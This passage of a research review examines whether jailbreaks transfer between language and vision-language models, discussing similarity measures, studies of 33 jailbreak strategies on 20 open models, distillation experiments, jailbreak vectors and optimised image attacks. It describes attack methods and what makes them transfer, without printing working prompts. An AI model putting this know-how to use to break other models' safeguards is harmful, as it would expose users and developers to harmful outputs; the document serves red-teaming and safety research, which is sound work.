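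Neighbour overlap scores depend on the number of images and on preprocessing. Using the ten nearest neighbours (k = 10), Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. As the set grows, the ten nearest neighbours get closer, so overlap depends on finer distinctions. The overlap was close to stable when k grew in proportion to the number of images (n), so figures from different studies are hard to compare unless k/n is similar. In the BLOOMZ family, leaving out the usual step of clipping extreme values changed the correlation between neighbour overlap and model size from 0.84 to −0.92.

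This dispute is about vision and language models, and mostly about whether they become more alike as they grow. For red-teaming, the level of similarity between two language models matters more, and Murphy and Brostow's 0.76 suggests that it can be high even on a global score that corrects for chance. The distinction between neighbours and distances is still relevant because a single linear map has to work for all inputs at once. If two models matched only in which inputs are neighbours, and not in the distances between them, a map that works for one group of requests could fail for another.

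### Why models agree most in the middle layers

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation for shared neighbourhoods in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (2026). They invented pairs of languages whose sentences are built from the top of a tree down, starting with abstract symbols and ending with words. The two languages in a pair shared the rules near the top but had different rules and words near the bottom, so a sentence and its translation had the same abstract structure. They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next word.

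Neighbourhoods of translated sentences matched best in the middle layers, even when a separate model had learned each language. According to the theory, the best way to predict the next word is to work up from the words to abstract symbols, then back down to a word. The middle layers hold the abstract symbols, which the languages share, while the layers near the input and output deal with the words. This explains where similarity appears, but not why models would agree more on neighbours than on distances.

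Doshi and colleagues also found the rotation problem in a trained network. They took a single model that had learned both languages, trained a probe on its hidden states for one language, and applied it unchanged to the other. The probe worked only if the model's training data had included enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Without them, the two languages had similar neighbourhoods, but the probe did not carry over even with more training data. Separately trained models have no equivalent of mixed sentences to align their coordinates, so an unchanged probe should be even less likely to work between them.

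### Similar hidden states, different answers

The theory predicts that similarity falls again towards the output. Usama and Chang found this in chat models, where average CKA fell from 0.875 before the decision point to 0.274 after it. Their study covered 800 problems and 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters, but most of their figures come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

The fall was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs, so it was not due to a few odd ones. Its exact size is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

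Untrained models with random parameters were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Width is unlikely to be the reason, because neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592 compared with 0.435) and its chance level is around 0.01. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared architecture and the inputs. Usama and Chang infer that training pushes models apart from a similar starting point. At the very least, a CKA of 0.8 between two trained models is not evidence that they learned the same things.

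Shuffling may not remove this kind of similarity, because both untrained models respond to the same inputs. Gröger and colleagues got a corrected CKA of 0 for random networks given the same random inputs, but real text has structure that random numbers lack. Comparing each trained pair with untrained versions of the same two models would be a useful extra check.

Similarity was also a poor guide to whether models would give the same answer. Average CKA was 0.951 on problems where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same one. It was higher on hard problems than on easy ones, averaging 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest, based on a correlation in six models, that models spread their attention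 more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which blurs the differences between the models.

Usama and Chang's correctness probe did only slightly better than guessing in a second model. The rotation problem may help explain this, because they describe no step that maps one model's hidden states onto the other's. Two models could share more information about correctness than this result suggests.

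The evidence that this information has little effect on the answers is thin. The lower figure, 1.5% of answers changed, comes from the only five problems that all 14 models solved. The higher one, 5.5%, is an average over eight models, with 60 to 100 problems each, and ranges from 3% to 7%. Usama and Chang did not test the effect of deleting a random part of the hidden states of the same size, so even this small effect may not be specific to correctness. The answers could be changed in other ways, though, since switching off a single attention head changed up to 63% of them in one model.

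### What a high score justifies

A high similarity score is a reason to try fitting a map to transfer a steering direction between two models. It doesn't justify copying the direction unchanged, which fails in the toy example even at a CKA of 1. An experiment is still needed to test whether the mapped direction changes the target model's behaviour.

A probe needs a map too, but it can work on information that the target never uses. A high score is therefore somewhat better evidence for probes than for steering, as long as it comes from the layer the probe reads and from inputs like those it will classify. Even then, CKA can miss the concept that matters, because the numbers that vary most dominate the score. In model A, the first number varies between 3 and −3 and the second between 1 and −1. If another model has the same first numbers but assigns the second numbers in an unrelated way, CKA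 is still 0.99. If the second number represented harm in model A, the other model's second number would be unrelated to harm despite the high score.

The two scores give the least support to explanations of why a model gave a particular answer, because neither measures which part of the prompt led to the answer or which components of the model produced it. High similarity in the earlier layers makes it reasonable to guess that two models encode a request in similar ways. It is a poor basis for claims about how they produce their answers, because the later layers can differ greatly and similar hidden states often came with different answers.

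Jailbreak prompts are the one kind of finding that a rotation between two language models' representations need not affect. The prompt passes through the target's own layers, and a rotated copy of the source model would respond to it exactly as the source does. (Optimised image attacks raise a separate question about rotation, discussed below.) Real models differ by more than a rotation, and most similarity scores come from captions, single words or exam questions, so a high score is only a weak reason to expect a jailbreak to transfer. Researchers can test directly on open-weight models whether neighbour overlap helps predict which jailbreaks transfer.

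## Twenty open models: does similarity predict which jailbreaks transfer?

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 open-weight chat models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters: seven versions of Meta's Llama 3, seven of Google's Gemma and six of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. When two models were very similar, the jailbreaks that were strong on one were usually the ones that worked on the other. This is the most direct evidence that shared representations help jailbreaks transfer, but model family could explain much of the result, and none of the 20 models was closed.

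### Strength, success and similarity

Angell and colleagues applied 33 known jailbreak strategies, such as giving the model a persona or putting the request into a cipher, to each of 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. Every model answered every prompt ten times, for about two million answers. GPT-4o mini, using instructions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

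A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of the ten. If a model refuses nine times and complies fully once, the strength is 0.1 and the success is 1.

For roughly a quarter of the prompts, the best and worst of the ten answers scored at least 0.75 apart, so a test that runs each attack once will record many failures that a second try would have turned into successes. Even ten tries may be too few. Angell (2026) said in a seminar talk about the work that some harmful answers turn up only once in thousands of samples.

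To score similarity, they used neighbour overlap on 10,000 harmless prompts, so that the score would not depend on how the models refuse. For each prompt they recorded the hidden state of the last token before the reply, 80% of the way through the layers, and found the 100 nearest neighbours. They then divided the number of neighbour links that two models share by the number that appear in either model. This gives lower numbers than the share of neighbours in common. If two models share s of 100 neighbours on average, the score is

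J = s / (200 − s)

so s = 200J / (1 + J). A score of 0.28 means about 44 shared neighbours out of 100, and a score of 0.5, which few pairs exceeded, means about 67. Two unrelated arrangements of the prompts would share about one.

Angell and colleagues chose 80% depth because it predicted transfer best. This probably makes the relation look somewhat stronger than it would on new models, because the depth that fits a given sample best does so partly by luck. Choosing the depth using half of the models and testing it on the other half would avoid this.

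### A transfer score that sets robustness aside

To measure transfer, they tested how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicts whether it succeeds on the target, counting a best score of at least 0.5 as a success. They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random one that failed on the target. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

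For example, suppose four jailbreaks have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the source, and only the first and third succeed on the target. There are four ways to pair a success with a failure. The success was stronger on the source in three of them (0.9 against 0.6, 0.9 against 0.1, and 0.3 against 0.1), so the AUROC is 0.75.

The AUROC depends on which jailbreaks succeed on the target and hardly at all on how many do, so it helps separate similarity from robustness, which the competition results could not do. In the toy model of strengths and thresholds, each attack is equally strong against every model, so every pair would have an AUROC of 1, however robust the target. When a real pair scores well below 1, the jailbreaks' order of strength differs between the two models (or ten answers were too few to tell). One can then ask whether the order differs less between similar models.

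AUROC can be high even when few jailbreaks transfer. If only 20 of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, and they were the 20 strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1 even if thousands of other prompts had broken the source but not the target. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair, which hides any asymmetry like the one between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 VL.

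### No similar pair had weak transfer

The paper counts each direction separately, so its twenty models form 380 pairs. Every pair with high similarity had a high AUROC, but so did some pairs with low similarity. In the seminar, Angell described the overall correlation as loose.

Because this relation is one-sided, only high similarity helps predict which jailbreaks transfer. Suppose an auditor has ranked a set of jailbreaks by their strength on model A and wants to know which to try first on model B. The ranking should be a good guide if the models are very similar, but if they are dissimilar it could be excellent or useless, and the auditor can't tell which from the similarity score. So low similarity isn't evidence that B is safe from the jailbreaks that work on A.

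Even the support for the one-sided claim depends on how many very similar pairs there were. If a fifth of all pairs had weak transfer and similarity made no difference, there would be about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of ten very similar pairs had weak transfer. The real probability is harder to calculate because each model belongs to 19 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

Model family is a bigger problem, because shared training data, tokenizers and safety training, or the distillation of small models from larger ones, could make the same jailbreaks work on two models and also make their hidden states alike. Counting the models in each family gives 57 same-family pairs out of 190, and Angell said that pairs from different families were less similar. A close relationship between models can also help probes transfer. The probes that Tan and colleagues trained on the original Llama-2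 7B Chat were about 75% accurate even on a fine-tuned version left out of their training.

The fairest test would use only the 133 pairs from different families. If similarity still predicted the AUROC among them, family could not be the whole explanation.

Angell and colleagues found a much tighter, roughly linear relation among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and concluded that the effect grows stronger with scale. That would support extending the result to large closed models, but it is based on only six of the 20 models, three of which are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The six models form 15 pairs, four of them within a family. If those four pairs have the highest similarity and the highest AUROC, they could account for much of the slope.

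Capability could also affect both measures. A very small model may be unable to decode a cipher, so no cipher-based jailbreak could get a useful answer from it. Ciphers would then be weak against both models in a small pair, and some might be strong against both models in a large pair. If models of similar capability also have similar representations, similarity and AUROC would rise together even if neither affected the other.

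Similarity also need not be the main predictor. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with whether suffixes, the optimised strings added to a request, transfer. The first concerns how the model internally represents the request before a suffix is added. Some requests may therefore make transfer easier regardless of which two models are involved.

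A member of the seminar audience raised a more basic objection. A model just before its refusal training and the same model just after would represent harmless prompts almost identically, but only the second would refuse harmful requests. Angell accepted that such counterexamples exist, but replied that harmless prompts make for a harder test, so a correlation found with them is more impressive. That is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but it doesn't help an auditor much, because all 20 models had already had safety training and the sample contained no pairs of the kind in the objection. An auditor who relies on similarity could go wrong when two models have similar general training but very different safety training.

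### Making two models more alike

A correlation among existing models can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to increase similarity directly. They took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair, the student, on the answers the other, the teacher, gave to harmless requests. They mixed in some of the student's own refusals because further training tends to weaken a model's safeguards. The student never saw the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

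Similarity rose in all three pairs. Training Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B raised the score most, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. When the teacher and student came from the same family, similarity barely changed, perhaps because such models are already very similar.

These increases may be slightly inflated. The 10,000 prompts used to measure similarity came from the same collection of 52,000 harmless instructions as the training data, so the students had probably trained on the same prompts used to compare them with their teachers.

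Transfer from student to teacher also rose during training in all three pairs. Angell and colleagues measured it by selecting the jailbreaks from the original set that were strong on the student and averaging their success on the teacher.

However, the average rose only because a different set of jailbreaks now counted as strong on the student. The teacher and the jailbreaks stayed the same, so no jailbreak could have become more effective against the teacher. Suppose ten jailbreaks are strong on the student at first and four of them work on the teacher, a transfer rate of 40%. If training makes the student resist five of the six that fail on the teacher, five strong jailbreaks remain. Four of those work on the teacher, so the rate rises to 80%.

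Something like this happened with at least one jailbreak. Angell described a well-known persona prompt that almost always worked on Qwen 2.5 7B and rarely on Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's answers to harmless requests, Qwen became much more resistant to the prompt. Qwen may have picked up some of Llama's weaknesses as well as this strength, which would also raise the average.

So testing jailbreaks on the student became a better way to predict which ones work on the teacher. That would be useful to a red-teamer, but it differs from finding that greater similarity between two models makes attacks more powerful.

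A second experiment comes closer to showing that. Angell and colleagues searched for new jailbreaks on each student before and after its training, then tried them on the teacher. The jailbreaks found after training transferred better in all three pairs, though only slightly better for the smallest models and considerably better for the largest.

### Did similarity cause the increase?

Training on a teacher's answers makes both the student's hidden states and its writing more like the teacher's. Either change could explain why jailbreaks transferred better. In the second experiment, the search looked for prompts that would draw out an answer in the student's own words. After training, those words were closer to what the teacher would write, which alone could have made the prompts more effective on the teacher.

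A text attack can transfer between two models simply because they behave the same way, as with the rotated copy of a model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves mathematically, in a simple setting, that two networks can produce the same outputs from the same inputs using different representations.

The student may also have copied its teacher's safety behaviour directly. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from training data that seem unrelated to it. Angell noted that this closely resembles the distillation experiment. König, Kazmi and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* that the evidence for subliminal learning had been qualitative. To measure it, they steered two teacher models to different degrees, trained students only on harmless data, and tested the students on 100 harmful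 requests. If safety behaviour passes from teacher to student this way, it could have raised transfer in Angell's experiment even if the overall similarity of the hidden states had no effect.

The timing is weak evidence against similarity as the direct cause of transfer. Neighbour overlap jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different course. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. If so, the similarity they raised and measured is at best a rough proxy for whatever drives transfer.

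A useful control would train the student on a third model's harmless answers instead. If transfer to the original teacher rose just as much, the cause would be something about the training itself. It would also help to know whether transfer rose within families, where training hardly changed similarity, because an increase there would show that transfer can improve without greater similarity.

Angell and colleagues seem to have become more careful about this. In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, they wrote that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer. In the abstract of the version for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, now titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, they wrote that raising similarity "systematically increases" it. Asked at the seminar whether the student had learned its new robustness from the teacher or gained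 it as a side effect of further training, Angell said there was not enough evidence to tell.

### Personas and ciphers

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that persona-style jailbreaks, which use ordinary language, transferred far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher. The paper's proposed explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

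There are simpler explanations. A cipher works only if the model can decode it, and Angell described how a model may misread a scrambled request and give a harmless answer to a different question. That failure reflects the model's ability, so it is weak evidence about whether two models share a safety weakness. Persona-style jailbreaks were also the most successful overall, so they might transfer more often because they are stronger.

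Not every persona worked on every model. Angell estimates that the prompt Qwen 2.5 7B learned to resist was highly effective on only three to six of the 20 models. Optimised strings like those of Zou and colleagues also transferred less well than the original paper had suggested.

### One weakness or several?

If different jailbreaks exploit different weaknesses, two models could share one weakness but not another, and a single similarity score would poorly predict which jailbreaks transfer between them. Two recent studies looked inside models for a mechanism common to different jailbreaks and reached opposite conclusions.

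Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, argue that different jailbreaks work through a shared mechanism. They studied 26 types of jailbreak on seven open-weight models. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector by taking the average hidden state at the end of the jailbroken requests and subtracting the average for the same requests in plain form. They then subtracted these vectors from the model's hidden states while it answered jailbreaks that had previously succeeded.

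In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, subtracting the vector reduced the success rate on these examples from 100% to at most 14% on average, whichever type of jailbreak the vector came from. Subtracting a random vector of the same size reduced it only to between 57% and 71%. Vectors from one type of jailbreak therefore also worked against other types, including ones that look nothing alike to a person.

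Ball and colleagues suspected that the common factor was a weaker internal signal that the request is harmful. To check, they removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the test. On most models, the vectors became much less effective at preventing jailbreaks. On Vicuna 13B, for instance, 48% of the jailbreaks succeeded when the researchers subtracted the altered vectors, compared with 2% when they subtracted the full ones. On MPT 7B the success rate rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%, so something other than the harm signal must have made the vectors effective there. The jailbreaks that weakened the harm signal most also did not have the highest success rates.

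Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, argue that different types of jailbreak work through different mechanisms. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on five open-weight models to predict, from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were at least 70% accurate on attack types seen in training, and over 80% on three of the models. On held-out types, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79% depending on the model and kind of probe, compared with about 50% for guessing. It stayed above 70% only on Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training.

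The probes had detected something that affects behaviour. When Kirch and colleagues used their best nonlinear probes to adjust the hidden states in one direction, average compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41%. Adjusting them in the other direction lowered it to 5%. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features, but acknowledge that their probes could have missed a universal one.

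Accuracy can also understate how well a probe works on a new type of attack. If the new attack succeeds far more often than those in the training data, the probe could rank its prompts correctly from weakest to strongest and still predict failure for too many of them. An AUROC would show how well the probe ranks the new prompts.

The two results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Ball's jailbreak vectors mostly point away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one pushes the model towards treating the request as harmful. Ball and colleagues built that direction in much the same way as Arditi and colleagues built their refusal direction. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless questions, such as one about yoga, so a push of this kind can probably also stop a jailbreak, however the jailbreak works. The experiment therefore shows that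 many jailbreaks can be overridden at the same point, but not that they all got past the model's safeguards in the same way.

Kirch's probes had a different task, which was to distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones. The features that determine success could vary between attacks even if every successful attack ends by weakening the same signal. The evidence from MPT 7B fits this explanation less well, since the vectors kept nearly all their effect without the harmfulness direction. But most findings from both studies are consistent with attacks reaching the same last step by different routes.

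It also fits the difference between personas and ciphers. Ball and colleagues left out the two standard ciphers, Base64 and ROT13, so their case for a common mechanism does not cover ciphers, which transferred worst in Angell's experiments. Angell, too, thought that several vulnerabilities were probably involved, with similarity as a general factor among them.

Neither study tested transfer between models, but their disagreement suggests a way to improve on Angell's analysis, which pooled all 33 strategies into one AUROC per pair. Some of that AUROC must come from differences between strategies, since personas can work better than ciphers on both models even if the best persona prompts differ. Calculating the AUROC separately for each type of jailbreak would show whether similarity also predicts which prompts transfer within a type.

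### No closed model in the test

Angell and colleagues cite the danger to closed models as a reason for their research, but they did not test it. In the first version of their paper, they describe the 20 models as "open-weight and black-box", but every model they list is open-weight. The abstract of the ICLR version mentions only 20 open-weight models, and in the 2026 seminar the closed target was still hypothetical.

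The 20 models were also fairly old, all dating from 2024, and limited in kind. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and none takes images or uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, although some of the largest open-weight models now do. The 33 strategies were already public, so developers of newer models have had time to train against them. Closed products may also have filters. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers because, they argue, training alone may not remove a weakness in the model's representations.

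Half of the analysis would still work on a closed model, because calculating the AUROC requires only the target's answers. The similarity score requires access to the model's internals, but a known family relationship could partly replace it. One could rank jailbreaks by their strength on gpt-oss-120B and on an unrelated open-weight model of similar robustness, then see which ranking better predicts what works on GPT-5. Because the AUROC sets overall robustness aside, this test would avoid the difficulty with the equal 70% success rates on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It would show whether a related open model is a better guide to a closed model than an unrelated one, though it would not separate the effects of shared representations from those of shared training data.

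## Image jailbreaks that did not transfer between models

Text jailbreaks have transferred between at least some models in every study so far. Optimised images have transferred much less well. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open-weight models that take both images and text. The images always worked on the models they were made for and almost never on others. The leading explanation is that transfer depends on whether two models' hidden states share the same coordinates.

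### Forty models and almost no transfer

Most vision-language models of this kind have three parts. A vision encoder turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the language model reads them alongside the text. Developers usually use an existing encoder and language model and train a new projector to connect them, so researchers can compare models that share one part and differ in another.

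Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 of the models one at a time. They adjusted an image's pixels step by step so that the same image would make harmful answers more likely across many requests. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. The attack succeeded on every model within 500 steps, whether or not its language model had been through safety training.

These images did not work on other models, even when the models shared a vision encoder or a language model. The result was the same whether or not the language model had safety training, and regardless of the starting image or set of requests.

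They then optimised images against groups of eight models at once, a technique that had improved transfer in earlier work on other attacks. Each of the three images jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

Every model attacked was easy to jailbreak with an image made for it. The difficulty of breaking the target is therefore not a good explanation for why images failed to transfer, though it may explain many of the failed text attacks.

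### Transfer between near-copies

Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer between models that were almost identical. Four models started with the same encoder, language model and untrained projector. One was trained on a single dataset and the others on that dataset plus additional data. An image made for the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model.

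Further training weakened the effect even within a single model. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack.

No image jailbreak transferred to one near-copy of the attacked model, even when the researchers optimised the image against eight closely related models. The same method produced almost the highest possible scores on the other targets. The near-copy's developers had trained its projector alone before training the projector and language model together, whereas the attacked model's two parts were trained together from the start. Training the projector first amounts to starting the joint training from a different projector, so Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the way image information enters the language model is critical.

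An outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed model. The method would be more realistic against a product that a company built by lightly fine-tuning an open-weight vision-language model.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, found a similar failure in Chameleon, a family of models that converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Images optimised on Chameleon 7B never worked on Chameleon 30B. On a LLaVA model, the same images raised the attack success rate only from 8.8% to 10.0%, while the best optimised text raised it by 32.5 percentage points.

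Part of this evidence is weak. Text attacks also succeeded at most 6.3% of the time on Chameleon 30B, so that model may just have been hard to break. Gradient-based optimisation also can't pass through the step that chooses tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the researchers replaced that step with two smooth approximations. In a separate test, images made with one approximation had a 0% success rate even on Chameleon 7B once the normal step was restored, so their failure on other models is uninformative. Images made with the other still worked 47.5% of the time on Chameleon 7B, so their failure on LLaVA is better evidence.

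### Why an internal attack can fail when an input attack works

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish input attacks, which change the data a model receives, from internal attacks, which change its hidden states directly, as steering does. Text enters every model as the same data, but they argue that an image acts more like an internal attack because it reaches the language model as vectors from a projector specific to that model.

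Their mathematical argument uses a very simple model,

f(x) = w·φ(x)

where φ(x) is the hidden state for input x, and w is the readout, a list of weights that turns the hidden state into one number. That number could be how strongly the model leans towards complying. A second model computes the same function using different hidden states, which an invertible matrix Q relates to those of the first:

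φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The two matrices cancel, so the outputs are equal:

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x) = f(x)

This holds for every input, including one that an attacker has altered. An input attack therefore has exactly the same effect on both models.

Now suppose the attacker adds the same push δ to both models' hidden states. The outputs become

first model: w·(φ(x) + δ) = f(x) + w·δ

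second model: w̃·(φ̃(x) + δ) = f(x) + w·Qδ

The effects are w·δ and w·Qδ. They match for every push δ only if Qᵀw = w, meaning that Q leaves the readout w unchanged. For a particular push, they could still match by chance.

For example, suppose the first model has a readout of (1, 0) and a hidden state of (3, 1), which gives an output of 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives the second model a readout of (0, 1) and a hidden state of (−1, 3), and its output is also 3. Adding (2, 0) to the first model's hidden state raises its output to 5. Adding the same vector to the second model's hidden state changes it to (1, 3), and the output stays at 3.

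Gupta and colleagues also work out what happens on average if Q is a random rotation (or reflection) in H dimensions. The most effective push of a given length points along w. The share of its effect that carries over is

R = w·Qw / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. R is as likely to be negative as positive, so the push makes the second model less compliant half of the time. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(πH)). Several of the language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that they tested have H = 4,096, which gives

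√(2 / (3.1416 × 4,096)) ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2% of the original effect. The chance that R reaches a size t is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For t = 0.1, or 10% of the original effect, this is

2·exp(−4,095 × 0.01 / 2) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁹

which is below 3 in a billion.

The chance of a large effect falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the average effect falls in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions. The paper incorrectly describes the size of the harm as falling exponentially.

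### Tests on real models

Gupta and colleagues first compared changes to pixels with changes to hidden states in ten image classifiers that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seed. They looked for a single change that would make the classifiers mistake one kind of object for another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on other classifiers as on the ones they were made for, or slightly less well. Changes to the hidden states mostly failed to transfer, although those made at the first layer sometimes transferred. The researchers suggest that this is because the classifiers had not yet diverged much by that layer.

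For language models, the researchers optimised 80 vectors to place before a harmful request, in the positions where token vectors would normally go. Unlike token vectors, these can take any values. Vectors from one model fit into another only if the two models have the same width, so the researchers used eight models in three groups, each with a single width. The attacks almost always failed on models they were not made for. But their success also varied a lot between runs on the model they were made for, which the researchers say limits their conclusions about language models.

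They also made text attacks on 16 vision-language models from Prismatic, the suite that supplied most of the models for the original image experiments. They optimised each text against two models and tried it, without an image, on the other 14. Success rates on those 14 ranged from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same attack. Text seemed to transfer better between models whose language models came from the same family, while a shared vision encoder made little or no difference.

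Schaeffer's images had failed even between models that shared a language model, so this result suggests that the obstacle for images lies in how they reach the language model, not in the language model itself. But a text attack that works on some models and scores 0% on others falls far short of the perfect transfer in the mathematical argument.

### When internal attacks did transfer

If mismatched coordinates are the problem, internal attacks should transfer between models whose coordinates match. To test this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Optimised vectors transferred consistently between these models, and many worked as well on the others as on the model they were optimised on.

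The researchers measured similarity on 100 text samples in two ways. One was CKA. The other was cosine similarity, which compares the two models' hidden states for the same text number by number, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The results were:

| Pairs of models | Average cosine similarity | CKA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned from the same Llama 3 model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
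| Developed independently | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Cosine similarity separated the pairs with good transfer from those without it, but CKA did not, because some independent pairs scored as high as the fine-tuned ones. This is expected, since CKA ignores rotation and the attack depends on it. The high CKA scores are probably also inflated, because the study used far fewer samples than dimensions and the paper's formula omits the usual step of subtracting averages.

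The evidence that cosine similarity is the better predictor is limited because the models compared were either very similar or very different. The similar models were copies of one parent after at most 800 steps of fine-tuning, and the dissimilar ones came from different developers. Without pairs of intermediate similarity, we can't tell whether transfer improves gradually as coordinates become more alike.

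Gupta and colleagues also got something like an image jailbreak to transfer. They altered the projector's output vectors rather than an image's pixels, optimising them against the language model alone. The altered vectors worked on other vision-language models. This supports the idea that the projector is the obstacle to transfer, but an attacker who can only upload an image cannot insert such vectors. The experiment is closer to the one on fine-tuned Llama models than to an attack on a closed product.

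The role of alignment is also less clear here. At the projector's output, no two of the vision-language models represented ordinary images alike. Their representations became similar only in the last layer, and only when the models shared a language model. The vectors presumably transferred because the language models processed them in similar ways, even though the projectors would have produced different vectors from the same image.

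### An image is an input too

The mathematical argument explains why vectors copied from one language model fail in another, but not why images fail to transfer. In Schaeffer's experiments, the target received the same pixels as the source and processed them with its own encoder and projector. If the target were a rotated copy of the source, its projector would be rotated to match its language model, and the image would work as well on the target as on the source.

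Real vision-language models must therefore respond differently to these images, and a rotation of hidden states cannot explain the difference. A plausible reason is that their projectors were trained independently. Projectors have to process ordinary photographs in similar ways for their models to be useful, but nothing in training ensures the same for an image that an optimiser has made very unlike any photograph. This would also explain why every attack failed on the near-copy with a differently trained projector.

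Chameleon complicates the distinction between text and images. It turns images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they enter the model much as text does, yet image jailbreaks did not transfer from it to LLaVA. Gupta and colleagues studied only models with separate projectors. They suggest that Chameleon models also represent images differently from one another, but did not test this. The lack of testing matters for closed models because, as they note, most of the largest models learn from text and images together instead of having an encoder added afterwards.

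Real models also aren't random rotations of one another. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between models and showed that at least part of the relation is regular enough to learn. A push that fails when copied directly from one model to another may therefore still work if a fitted map translates it first.

Two models can also give nearly the same outputs even though no matrix turns one model's hidden states into the other's. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that if two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then under a mild condition an invertible matrix relates their final hidden states, as Q does in the argument above. Such a matrix is no longer guaranteed when the probabilities are only almost the same. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models that no matrix relates,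 with an average difference in output as small as one likes. Both models in a pair are nearly certain of the same answer for each input, but they arrange the possible answers differently in representation space.

Two chatbots that give similar answers may therefore have no simple map between their internal representations. The 1.2% figure illustrates how badly a copied push can do, but real pairs of models could do better or worse. A real push also passes through many more layers before it affects the answer, and even a random push can change behaviour, as one did in Ball and colleagues' experiment.

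### Did the images fit one model too closely?

Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested a simpler explanation, that an image gives the search too much freedom. An attack of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 10 to the power of nearly 2 million. With so many options, the search can easily find one that exploits quirks of the source model. This would also explain why breaking eight models at once took no longer than breaking one.

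The experiments with optimised vectors don't show which of the two explanations is right. Eighty vectors of 4,096 numbers each also give the search a great deal of freedom, so they could have failed to transfer for either reason. They did transfer between fine-tuned copies, but that doesn't settle the question, because near-copies probably share the same quirks. Changes to pixels, however, transferred between image classifiers even though each picture contains 3,072 numbers, far more than 20 tokens do. So freedom alone does not prevent transfer, at least when the goal is to change a label.

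More recent work supports the idea that the images fitted their source models too closely. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces UltraBreak, an attack that limits which images the search can produce and changes the search's objective. Its images transferred significantly better than those from earlier methods. Schaeffer and colleagues had avoided claiming that transferable image jailbreaks were impossible, and had predicted that tighter constraints on the search might be needed.

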